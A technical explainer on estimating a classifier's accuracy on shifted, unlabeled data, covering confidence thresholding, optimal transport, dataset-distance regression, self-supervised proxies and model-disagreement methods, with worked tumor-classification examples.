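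The score can be confidence or another measure of certainty. In the example, eight of the ten source predictions are above a threshold of .65, which matches the source accuracy of 80%. Seven of the ten target predictions are above .65, so ATC estimates 70%. With so few images, the choice of threshold matters. A threshold of .68 would fit the source data equally well, but the target prediction with confidence .66 would fall below it and the estimate would be 60%. With thousands of source images, neighboring confidences are so close together that this ambiguity mostly disappears.

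ATC does not require every prediction above the threshold to be right. The two source mistakes might have had confidences of .93 and .55. The prediction at .93 would then be a mistake counted as correct, and the one at .62 a correct prediction counted as a mistake, and the two would cancel out. For any dataset,

ATC estimate − true accuracy = share of wrong predictions above t − share of right predictions below t

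Step 1 makes the right-hand side zero on source data. ATC assumes that it is also zero on target data, which means that step 1 would choose the same threshold using labeled target data.

### Why the threshold can survive a change in spurious correlation

Garg and colleagues analyzed a simple model in which this assumption holds exactly. Each input has a reliable feature u, whose sign always gives the correct class, and a spurious feature v, which is +1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as u. The classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. It would classify every input correctly if it ignored v, but classifiers trained on a limited sample tend to give v some weight.

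In a numerical version, u is spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5 for tumors and between −4.5 and −0.5 for healthy tissue. The classifier computes a raw score of 2u + 3v and predicts a tumor if the score is positive. In the source data, v matches the label in 80% of images.

When v matches the label, the classifier is always right, with a confidence of at least 98%. When v does not match, a tumor has a score of 2u − 3, which is negative for u below 1.5, so the classifier is wrong on a quarter of these tumors. By symmetry, it is also wrong on a quarter of the mismatched images of healthy tissue. Mismatched images make up 20% of the source data, so the overall error is 5% and the accuracy is 95%.

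ATC needs a threshold with 5% of the source images below it, which here is a confidence of .73. The images below it are the mismatched ones with |u| between 1 and 2. The model gets half of these wrong and half right. The right ones, with |u| between 1.5 and 2, offset the more confident mistakes above the threshold, where |u| is between 0.5 and 1.

Now suppose v matches the label in only 20% of target images. The mismatched group grows from 20% to 80% of the data, but the images within it have the same distribution as before. The model still misclassifies a quarter of them, and a quarter still fall below the threshold, so the true error and ATC's estimate both rise to 20%. The same reasoning works for any strength of the spurious correlation.

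AC and DoC fail here because they depend on the confidence values as well as their order. Doubling both weights would leave every prediction unchanged but make the classifier more confident. ATC's threshold would rise along with the confidences, so its estimate would not change.

| Data | True accuracy | ATC | AC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: v matches in 80% of images | 95% | 95% | 96.7% | 95% |
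| Target: v matches in 20% | 80% | 80% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| Target: v matches in 80%, but u only reaches 1.75 | 84% | 88% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The last row shows ATC failing when the range of the reliable feature shrinks, as it might if B's tumors were at an earlier stage and looked less different from healthy tissue. If the absolute value of u lies between 0.5 and 1.75, the classifier is wrong on 80% of mismatched images, but only 60% of them are below the threshold. The confident mistakes between 0.5 and 1 remain, but half of the range of correct predictions that balanced them, from 1.75 to 2, is gone. ATC therefore overestimates accuracy, as Garg and colleagues found in their version of the model. The bias depends on how far the range shrinks. With these numbers, a reduction from 4.5 to 2.5 would not cause this bias, because all the balancing predictions would remain.

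Garg and colleagues also bounded the error caused by a limited source sample. If the classifier relies positively on v, the bound depends on the number of mismatched source images, since only these determine the threshold. The threshold is therefore less reliable when the spurious feature is almost always right in the source data.

It is also easy to construct a case where AC is right and ATC is wrong. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated confidence scores and drew labels to match them, so that the classifier was calibrated before and after the shift. As they moved predictions from high to lower confidence, true accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC's estimates followed it closely, while ATC's fell further and further below it. A calibrated prediction with confidence .6 is right 60% of the time, but ATC counts it as a mistake if the threshold is .65. As such predictions become more common, the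 correct predictions below the threshold come to outnumber the mistakes above it, and ATC's estimate is too low.

### How to order the predictions

ATC needs a score that ranks predictions from least to most certain. Garg and colleagues tried confidence and negative entropy, Σ_j f_j(x) log f_j(x), which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer classes. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC gives the same estimate with any two scores that rank all possible probability vectors in the same order, although the thresholds differ.

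With two classes, the choice of score does not change ATC's estimate. Confidence, negative entropy, the sum of squared probabilities and several measures of distance from a 50–50 split all increase with the larger probability, so they produce the same ranking. Temperature scaling also preserves this ranking, so it does not change the estimate either.

With three or more classes, confidence and negative entropy can rank predictions differently. For example, confidence ranks a prediction with probabilities (.60, .20, .20) above one with (.55, .45, 0), but negative entropy ranks them the other way because the second prediction gives one class zero probability. Temperature scaling can also change the order of predictions, which helps explain why it affects ATC on datasets with many classes.

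Maaz and colleagues compared six scores on three text datasets, using DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. They varied the number of classes from 2 to 77 and resampled the validation data 1,000 times for each setting. They judged the differences between scores small and recommended confidence, which is the fastest to compute and was most often the best on the two datasets with more classes. However, they used each dataset's ordinary validation and test sets, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the scores rank under shift. In Garg and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, whether confidence or negative entropy did better depended on the shift. After temperature scaling, negative entropy had a mean absolute error of 0.8 points on natural shifts and 4.9 on artificial corruptions, while confidence had errors of 2.2 and 2.5.

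A single threshold can also hide differences between classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared the usual estimators with versions that fit a separate correction for each class. It tested how well they estimated sensitivity and precision, which describe performance on particular classes. In one test on CIFAR-10 with synthetic shifts, separate thresholds reduced ATC's error from 17.1 to 8.5 points, and separate corrections reduced DoC's from 26.4 to 14.0.

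### Confidence optimal transport

AC, DoC and ATC reduce each prediction to one number and ignore which class the classifier chose. If half of A's images show tumors and the classifier predicts tumors in only a quarter of B's, something has changed, but average confidence may not reflect it.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) uses this information. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, and Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, developed the theory. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. COT applies it to the classifier's probabilities on the target data and the labels in the source data:

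COT estimate = 1 − W(target probabilities, source labels)

The method assigns a label to each target prediction, keeping the labels at their source frequencies. It chooses the assignment that maximizes the average probability the classifier gave the assigned labels. That average is the estimate, and W is 1 minus the estimate.

Suppose half the source images show tumors, and the classifier gives four target images tumor probabilities of .9, .2, .1 and .1. Its confidences are .9, .8, .9 and .9, so AC estimates 87.5% accuracy. COT has to assign "tumor" to two of the four images, and it picks the first two because they have the highest tumor probabilities. The probabilities of the assigned labels are then .9, .2, .9 and .9, so COT estimates 72.5%. If half the target images really show tumors, the classifier missed at least one, because it predicted only one tumor. Its accuracy therefore cannot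 be above 75%, which rules out AC's estimate.

AC is the same calculation without the restriction on class frequencies. It matches every prediction to its most probable label, so COT's accuracy estimate can never be higher than AC's. Lu and colleagues found that AC's errors on corrupted CIFAR images grew with the mismatch between the predicted and true class frequencies. If the true frequencies have not changed, COT's predicted error rate is at least half of this mismatch.

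COT relies on the class frequencies staying the same. If tumors are rarer at B, it counts correct "healthy" predictions as mistakes. It is also no better than AC if the classifier's mistakes cancel out between classes. A classifier that mistakes tumors for healthy tissue as often as the reverse can predict the right share of tumors at any level of accuracy, and COT then depends on calibration just as AC does.

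COTT combines COT with the threshold idea from ATC. It sets a threshold on the matching cost so that the share of source examples above it equals the source error rate, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples below it. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a few matches with very high costs. Deng and colleagues also combine confidence with class information, by measuring how widely the predictions are spread over the classes.

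Both versions of COT need more target data than ATC because they compare whole distributions. In Lu and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, COT beat ATC with 1,000 or more target examples, but its estimates got worse with only one or two examples per class. Exact matching takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, so for large datasets the researchers split the data into batches and averaged the estimates. A batch of 10,000 took about ten seconds.

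### Adding up probabilities for tabular data

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for tabular data, such as loan or patient records, because one class may be rare or one kind of mistake more serious. To estimate other measures, NannyML, a company that makes open-source monitoring software, extended AC into a method called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) was an early paper to use it. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) developed its theory more fully in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*.

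CBPE uses the calibrated probability s_i that example i belongs to the positive class. A positive prediction with s_i = .9 counts as 0.9 of a true positive and 0.1 of a false positive. The expected counts are

- true positives = Σ s_i over positive predictions
- false positives = Σ (1 − s_i) over positive predictions
- false negatives = Σ s_i over negative predictions
- true negatives = Σ (1 − s_i) over negative predictions

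Suppose the classifier in the ten-image example predicts "tumor" with confidences .98, .90, .77, .66 and .57, and "healthy" with the other five. The expected counts are 3.88 true positives, 1.12 false positives, 1.37 false negatives and 3.63 true negatives. The accuracy estimate is (3.88 + 3.63)/10 = 75.1%, the same as AC's. But CBPE also estimates precision, the share of predicted tumors that are real, at 3.88/5 = 77.6%, and recall, the share of real tumors found, at 3.88/5.25 = 73.9%.

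Dividing expected counts only approximates recall and the F1 score, since the number of real positives is uncertain. For small samples, Kivimäki and colleagues instead calculate the full probability distribution of each measure, which also gives confidence intervals. In simulations with samples of 100 or more, the approximation made almost no difference.

They tested CBPE on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of shifted tabular data, using samples of 500 rows. On source data, the accuracy estimates were off by at most 0.41 points on average. Results on target data varied widely:

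| Dataset | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Calibration error on target | Average error of the accuracy estimate on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 3.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 14.8 points | 6.2 points |
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 31.9 points | 31.6 points |

On ASSISTments, which contains records from an online tutoring system, CBPE would have estimated an accuracy of about 90% for a classifier that was right less than 60% of the time. The calibration error on the source data was only 0.26 points, so there was no sign of the problem there. On College Scorecard, the classifier was miscalibrated but the accuracy estimate was still good, because overconfidence on some predictions offset underconfidence on others. These errors did not cancel for precision, where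 the estimate was off by 2.8 points.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), for two-class tabular data under covariate shift. PAPE adapts the calibration to the shifted inputs before adding up the probabilities. This addresses cases like the two scanners, where the mix of inputs changes but their labels do not. If the relationship between inputs and labels changes, a model can remain confident in predictions that are now wrong (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026), and recalibrating on old labels cannot reveal these errors.

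## Predicting accuracy from dataset statistics and self-supervised tasks

The methods in this section compute a single statistic for the whole target dataset. Most then need labeled examples of shifted data to convert that statistic into an accuracy estimate. Developers can produce these examples by altering labeled source images, as they do for the regression on the difference of confidences.

### Regressing accuracy on distance

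Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, introduced an approach called AutoEval:

1. Take labeled source images from outside the training set.
2. Make many altered copies of the whole set. For each copy, Deng and Zheng replaced the backgrounds with part of a random photograph and applied three of six other changes, such as rotating the images or changing their brightness. The objects stay the same, so the labels remain correct.
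3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and the copy's distance from the source data.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from distance.
5. Measure the target data's distance and read off the predicted accuracy.

The copies form a "meta-dataset", in which each example is itself a dataset. Deng and Zheng made 3,000 copies for handwritten digits and 1,600 for photographs of 12 kinds of object.

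They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the classifier's internal features (the activations just before its output layer) on the two datasets. If μ is the mean feature vector and Σ the covariance matrix,

distance = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at hospital A, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 at hospital B. The distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the altered copies follow the line "accuracy = 90% − 8 × distance", the estimate for B is 80%.

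Across the altered copies, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91. But the distance doesn't depend on the direction of the shift, so a mean of 1 at B would give the same distance as a mean of 3, even if one change made tumors easier to recognize and the other made them harder.

This problem appeared on Caltech, whose photographs mostly show one prominent object against a simple background. They are easy to classify but look very different from the training photographs, so the line predicted an accuracy far below the true one. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network that takes the distance, the mean features and a summary of the covariances as input, so it can learn that some large shifts do not reduce accuracy.

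| Target data | True accuracy | Line fitted to distance | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (scanned digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The network's results on digits are impressive because the true accuracies vary widely. Its results on photographs are weaker evidence because its mean absolute error was 2.9 points, and guessing 90% every time would have given 2.8.

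AutoEval assumes that the altered copies resemble the real shift. Deng and Zheng point out that if the target images belonged to entirely different classes, the regression would still output an accuracy estimate, which would be wrong.

### Guessing an image's rotation

A large distance between datasets does not always lower accuracy, so it may be better to test the features on a task that the network can fail. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) used a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answers come from the data without human labeling. They rotated each image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and had the network predict the angle. Since they had chosen the angles themselves, they could measure rotation accuracy on any unlabeled dataset.

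Their network learns both tasks together, with one set of shared layers and two output layers, one for the class and one for the angle. Across 500 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, class accuracy and angle accuracy had a correlation of 0.977. On photographs of 12 kinds of object, the correlation was 0.883. As in AutoEval, they fitted a line to the results on the altered datasets, then used it to estimate class accuracy on new datasets from angle accuracy.

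The two tasks depend on the same features, so a shift that damages those features should lower both accuracies. On Caltech, the method predicted 90.7% when the true accuracy was 92.6%, avoiding the large error of the distance-based line. It did worse on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, where it predicted 91.9% and the true accuracy was 88.2%. The network's accuracy on the original test set was about 94.8%, so the method predicted less than half of the drop.

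The link should break when a shift makes only one of the tasks harder. Unfamiliar breeds of dog may be harder to classify but no harder to turn the right way up. The self-supervised task must also be possible, and Deng and colleagues note that even a human cannot tell how a ball has been rotated. Patches of tissue have no natural upright position either, so rotation would be a poor choice for hospital B.

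The method also requires control over the classifier's training. Training jointly on rotation prediction did not reduce classification accuracy, but training jointly on jigsaw puzzles, where performance also correlated well with classification accuracy, reduced it by about 2 points. For classifiers that were already trained, Guillory and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained only a rotation predictor on top of them. On synthetic corruptions, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 9.3 points on average, compared with 7.6 for estimates based on average confidence.

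### Scoring the predictions as a whole

*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) uses the classifier's probabilities on the entire target dataset. It arranges them in a matrix P with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. The score is the nuclear norm of P, which is the sum of its singular values, divided by its largest possible value:

score = ‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) · n)

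The nuclear norm is high when predictions are confident and also spread over many classes. With four images and two classes, it gives these results:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two images in each class | 100% | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four images in one class | 100% | 0.71 |
| 50–50 on every image | 50% | 0.50 |

The score therefore drops when a classifier starts putting everything in one class, a failure that average confidence doesn't detect. But it also drops when the classes really are unbalanced. A perfect classifier that is certain of every prediction scores 1 if half the images show tumors and 0.89 if a tenth do. Like confidence optimal transport, the score doesn't detect confident mistakes that cancel out between classes.

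Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, proposed a score that is cheaper to compute because it needs no singular values:

score = ( (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij⁴ )^¼

Here p_ij is the probability that image i belongs to class j. The usual formula for turning raw scores into probabilities takes the exponential of each score z, which can magnify errors. If the predictions on the dataset are uncertain overall, MaNo replaces the exponential with 1 + z + z²/2. For two classes with raw scores of 4 and 2, this lowers the confidence in the first class from 0.88 to 0.72.

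The justification for MaNo depends on the assumption that few images lie near the boundaries between classes, so that distance from a boundary is a sign of a reliable prediction. MaNo's score is not on the same scale as accuracy. With ten classes, it is 0.56 if the classifier gives a single class all the probability for every image, and 0.10 if it gives every class the same probability.

### Measuring how the model would change

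Other scores depend on how the model's weights would change if it trained on the target data. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) measures this change with the gradient of the loss. Its method, GdScore, labels each target image with the model's own prediction if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and with a random class otherwise. It then computes the norm of the gradient for the last layer only. A larger norm suggests lower accuracy.

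The random labels keep the method from treating every prediction as correct. However, a confident mistake keeps its wrong label and produces little gradient, so GdScore relies on mistakes having low confidence. The researchers also proved a bound relating gradients to the true loss, but it uses gradients calculated with the true target labels, and the method has to substitute labels it generates itself.

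Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, went further and trained a new model:

1. Label the target inputs with the tested model's predictions.
2. Start from the pretrained network that the tested model started from, and train it on these labels.
3. Train another copy of the pretrained network on the same number of source examples.
4. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. A larger distance suggests a higher error.

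A linear model shows why this can reveal errors that confidence misses. Suppose the second of two input features is always 0 in the source data, and the model has learned the weights (1, 0). The model then outputs 1 for a target input (1, s), for every s. If the correct output also depends on the second feature, the error grows with s, but no method that uses only the output can detect this.

A new linear model, trained from weights of zero to output 1 for the input (1, s), learns the weights (1, s)/(1 + s²). Their distance from (1, 0) is s/√(1 + s²). This is 0 for s = 0, 0.71 for s = 1 and 0.95 for s = 3, so the distance grows with the unfamiliar feature.

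The projection norm grows by the same amount whether or not the shifted feature affects the correct output. Yu and colleagues found that it typically overestimated error under label shift because it also responds to harmless differences.

The projection norm also needs enough target data to train a useful model. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its R² (the share of the variation in error that a fitted line explains) fell from 0.97 with 5,000 target images to 0.47 with 100. Training on the true target labels instead of the model's predictions made the projection norm much less accurate.

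In one experiment with CIFAR-100, the projection norm's errors had almost no correlation with those of the confidence methods, rotation prediction or agreement between models. Averaging the projection norm with average thresholded confidence raised R² from 0.978 to 0.982.

### Why a good correlation may not give a good estimate

Guillory and colleagues tested whether regressions fitted on synthetic shifts also work on natural ones. They used 12 types of ImageNet classifier and fitted the regressions on one group of artificial corruptions. On a different group of corruptions, Fréchet distance predicted accuracy with a mean absolute error of 3.9 points, about half the error of average confidence.

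On six natural shifts, including sketches and video frames, average confidence had an error of 9.2 points, and Fréchet distance did worse. Two measures of how easily a second classifier can distinguish source from target images barely improved on the 23-point error from assuming that accuracy doesn't change. Only methods based on the model's output probabilities beat average confidence, and the regression on the difference of confidences did best, with an error of 5.0 points. Nonlinear regressions followed the same pattern.

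A statistic can correlate perfectly with accuracy within each type of shift and still give bad estimates across types. Suppose a model's accuracy is 70%, 60% and 50% on corrupted images at distances of 5, 10 and 15, but 50%, 40% and 30% on sketches at the same distances. A line fitted to the corrupted images would overestimate accuracy on the sketches by 20 points at every distance.

This matters for MaNo, GdScore and the projection norm because their evaluations relied mainly on R² and rank correlation. A high R² means that a line fits the relationship between score and accuracy well across the target datasets, but finding that line requires the true accuracies. Someone with only unlabeled target data has to fit the line on other labeled, shifted data and hope that it also holds for the target.

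The relationship can also depend on how the classifier was trained. For one classifier trained on artificially altered images, even the regression on the difference of confidences predicted accuracy no better than average confidence did. This is probably because such training makes a classifier unusually good at handling the alterations used to fit the regression.

### Evaluators that learn from many models

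AutoEval has to fit a new regression for each classifier. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead trained one evaluator on many models. Their system, MetaEvaluator, is a small neural network that takes three measures of the shift, including Fréchet distance, and a list of 512 numbers describing the model under test. Training alternates between adjusting these numbers for each model and adjusting the shared evaluator. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system learns to adapt quickly to new tasks.

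To evaluate a new model, the researchers run it on labeled reference datasets and adjust only its 512 numbers, keeping the evaluator fixed. The target data need no labels. The adjustment takes about three steps, and the whole evaluation takes one to two minutes.

The researchers built a synthetic collection of 2.5 million images and 3.4 million database questions for about $950. They used generative models to vary the images' lighting, materials, camera position, background and context. MetaEvaluator's accuracy estimates for new image classifiers were off by 3.8 points on average, compared with 11.8 for AutoEval. For models that turn questions into database queries, the errors were 3.7 and 12.0 points. For models with only text output available, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, MetaEvaluator's average error was 4.7 points.

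MetaEvaluator still depends on being trained on similar cases. Its error rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points when the training pool covered less than a quarter of the test architectures, and to 6.8 points when the researchers cut the coverage of the synthetic data to a quarter or less. Simulating a wider range of shifts may therefore reduce the transfer problem that Guillory and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove the need to anticipate the shift.

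### Using a foundation model as a second opinion

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* replaces the missing labels with a mixture of predictions from the tested classifier and a foundation model. Its method, FRAP, uses CLIP or SigLIP as the foundation model, since both can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. The foundation model's raw probabilities are often nearly equal for all classes, so FRAP first fits a temperature on the unlabeled target data to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.

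Suppose the classifier gives an image a tumor probability of .9 and the foundation model gives it .4. Their confidences are .9 and .6, so their weights are .6 and .4, and the mixture's tumor probability is .7. FRAP scores the prediction by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the mixture's and adding the results, which gives .9 × .7 + .1 × .3 = .66. If the foundation model had given a tumor probability of .6, the score would have been .72. FRAP then converts the scores into an accuracy with a threshold, as average thresholded confidence does.

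Across 18 groups of target datasets, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 10.3 points for treating CLIP's own predictions as the correct labels. But replacing the foundation model with random predictions raised FRAP's error only to 8.1 points, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the tested classifier's confidence and the threshold.

Fitting the temperature on target data did not always help. With SigLIP, a fixed temperature gave an error of 5.7 points and the fitted one gave 7.3. The benefit also depends on how well the foundation model handles the subject, and a model trained on general web images may not help much with images of stained tissue.

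## Disagreement between models as an estimate of error

FRAP compares a classifier's predictions with those of one foundation model. Other methods compare several models with one another and estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Three classifiers with independent mistakes

Suppose hospital B runs three tumor classifiers whose mistakes are independent, so knowing that one is wrong on an image says nothing about whether the others are. Let a_i be the accuracy of classifier i and A_ij the agreement between classifiers i and j. With two classes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A_ij = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j). This can be rewritten as

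2A_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of B's images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two equations that include classifier 1 and dividing by the remaining one gives

(2a_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a_1 − 1 is 0.8 and a_1 is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3.

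Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) gave this solution in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. It needs at least three classifiers, because two provide only one equation for two unknown accuracies. It also assumes that the classifiers beat chance, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%.

Shared mistakes distort the estimates. The table applies the formula to classifiers with the same true accuracies but different patterns of mistakes.

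| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if all mistakes are independent | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if 1 and 2 are both wrong on 6% of images | 96.2% | 84.6% | 67.3% |
| Estimate if all three are wrong on the same 10% of images | 99.5% | 90.4% | 80.3% |

If their errors were independent, classifiers 1 and 2 would both be wrong on only 2% of images. If they are both wrong on 6%, they agree more often, which raises their estimated accuracies and lowers classifier 3's. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data in Method-of-Moments Latent Variable Estimation* (2021) derives this pattern for a closely related three-source estimator and shows that more unlabeled data does not remove the bias.

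When all three classifiers are wrong on the same 10% of images, every accuracy estimate is about 10 points too high. The classifiers agree on these images, so the formula counts their shared mistakes as correct predictions.

### Weaker forms of independence

Classifiers may share mistakes because one class is harder than the other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allowed for this in a model of errors in patient records. The model assumes that observers make independent errors given the true answer, and it gives each observer a separate error rate for each possible answer. Every observer can therefore have a higher error rate on tumors than on healthy tissue. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating the probability of each true answer from the current error rates and updating the error rates from those probabilities.

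EM can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoided this for two-class problems by working with covariances. If each prediction f_i is coded as +1 or −1, then for any two classifiers

covariance(f_i, f_j) = (1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)

where π_i is the average of classifier i's accuracies on the two classes and b is the difference between the class frequencies. This has the same form as the agreement formula, with an extra factor for class imbalance. Covariances among three classifiers at a time determine b, and each classifier's accuracy on each class follows. The method assumes that more than half of the classifiers beat chance.

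This kind of independence still fails if some tumors are harder than others for every classifier. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) addressed part of this problem. Its method needs only one model, but the model's input must have three parts that are independent given the label, and the model must add up a separate score from each part. A scan, a blood test and a questionnaire might qualify, but three pieces of one tissue image probably would not, because the same stain affects them all.

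Steinhardt and Liang also consider labels with subtypes, such as the different ways people write the digit 4. The parts then need to be independent only within each subtype, provided the scores carry enough information to separate the subtypes. The target data can be very different from the source data, which is a major advantage over methods that reuse source labels. But the method cannot detect whether the labels have swapped meanings, so it reports the lowest error among all ways of matching them.

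Platanios, Blum and Mitchell also tried to avoid assuming that classifiers make mistakes independently. With N classifiers, there are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each group of classifiers that might be wrong together, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates. Many sets of error rates fit the agreement rates, so their method picks the set in which the mistakes are closest to independent. On two real-world datasets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

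With only three classifiers, this doesn't help in the example above, because the agreements are consistent with fully independent errors and the method would return the same inflated estimates. With more classifiers, the agreements may be inconsistent with independent errors, which shows that some mistakes are shared, but the method still can't detect mistakes that every classifier makes.

Relations between classes can expose some of the errors that agreeing classifiers share. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach*, combine agreement with logical constraints, such as the rule that an input can belong to only one of several classes. If all the "city" classifiers and all the "fruit" classifiers accept the same phrase, at least one group is wrong even though its classifiers all agree.

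### Two copies of one network

Copies of one network are easy to produce, but their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If two copies each have an error rate of 20%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if they are never wrong together. With independent mistakes and two classes, they would disagree on 32%.

In practice, the disagreement is often close to the error rate. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers on separate parts of a training set and compared them on test data from the same source. The classifiers included neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and decision trees on 92 small tabular tasks. Agreement was approximately equal to accuracy, even for inaccurate classifiers. With two classes, each classifier therefore shares about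 half of its mistakes with the other.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that error and disagreement were equal only on average and differed on many individual inputs. This did not fit the simple explanation that every copy gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the rest, in which case a copy would match the label exactly as often as it matches another copy. They also warned that the equality holds less well on data unlike the training data.

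*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the copies can share their training data. This makes the method much more practical, since a developer does not have to split the labeled data. The table shows the paper's averages over 100 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
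|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Copies trained on the same images disagreed somewhat less often than they made errors, as one would expect. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, their test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks of different widths, depths and training settings, generally with an R² above 0.85. This dropped to around 0.7 when the researchers separately analyzed networks trained with and without altered versions of the images.

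### The theorem connecting disagreement to calibration

Jiang and colleagues proved that expected disagreement equals expected error if the copies, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose 90% of all copies that the training procedure could produce predict "tumor" for each image in a group. Two randomly chosen copies then disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

If the votes are calibrated, 90% of these images really show tumors. A random copy is wrong on 10% of the tumors and on 90% of the healthy images, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The true labels have the same distribution as the votes, so a copy differs from the label as often as it differs from another copy.

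For any number of classes, let h_k(x) be the share of copies that vote for class k on input x. The copies satisfy class-aggregated calibration if, for every q between 0 and 1,

Σ_k P(Y = k and h_k(X) = q) = q · Σ_k P(h_k(X) = q)

Class-aggregated calibration requires that, among all pairs of an input and a class that receives a share q of the votes, the class is correct in a fraction q of the pairs. Ordinary calibration covers only the top class for each input, which is not enough when there are more than two classes. Class-aggregated calibration does not require each class to be calibrated separately, because deviations in different classes can cancel out.

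The theorem follows by multiplying both sides by q and adding up over all values of q. The left side becomes

Σ_q q · Σ_k P(Y = k and h_k(X) = q) = E[h_Y(X)]

which is the average share of votes for the correct class, or the expected accuracy of a random copy. The right side becomes

Σ_q q² · Σ_k P(h_k(X) = q) = E[Σ_k h_k(X)²]

Let h_k(X) be the fraction of trained copies of a model that vote for class k on input X. Two independently chosen copies both vote for class k with probability h_k(X)², so their expected agreement is the sum of h_k(X)² over all classes, averaged over inputs. If the votes are calibrated, so that class k is correct a fraction q of the time when h_k(X) = q, then a copy's expected accuracy is the same quantity, and its expected error equals the expected disagreement. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a short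 proof of this kind and noted that it also applies to the probabilities of a single network.

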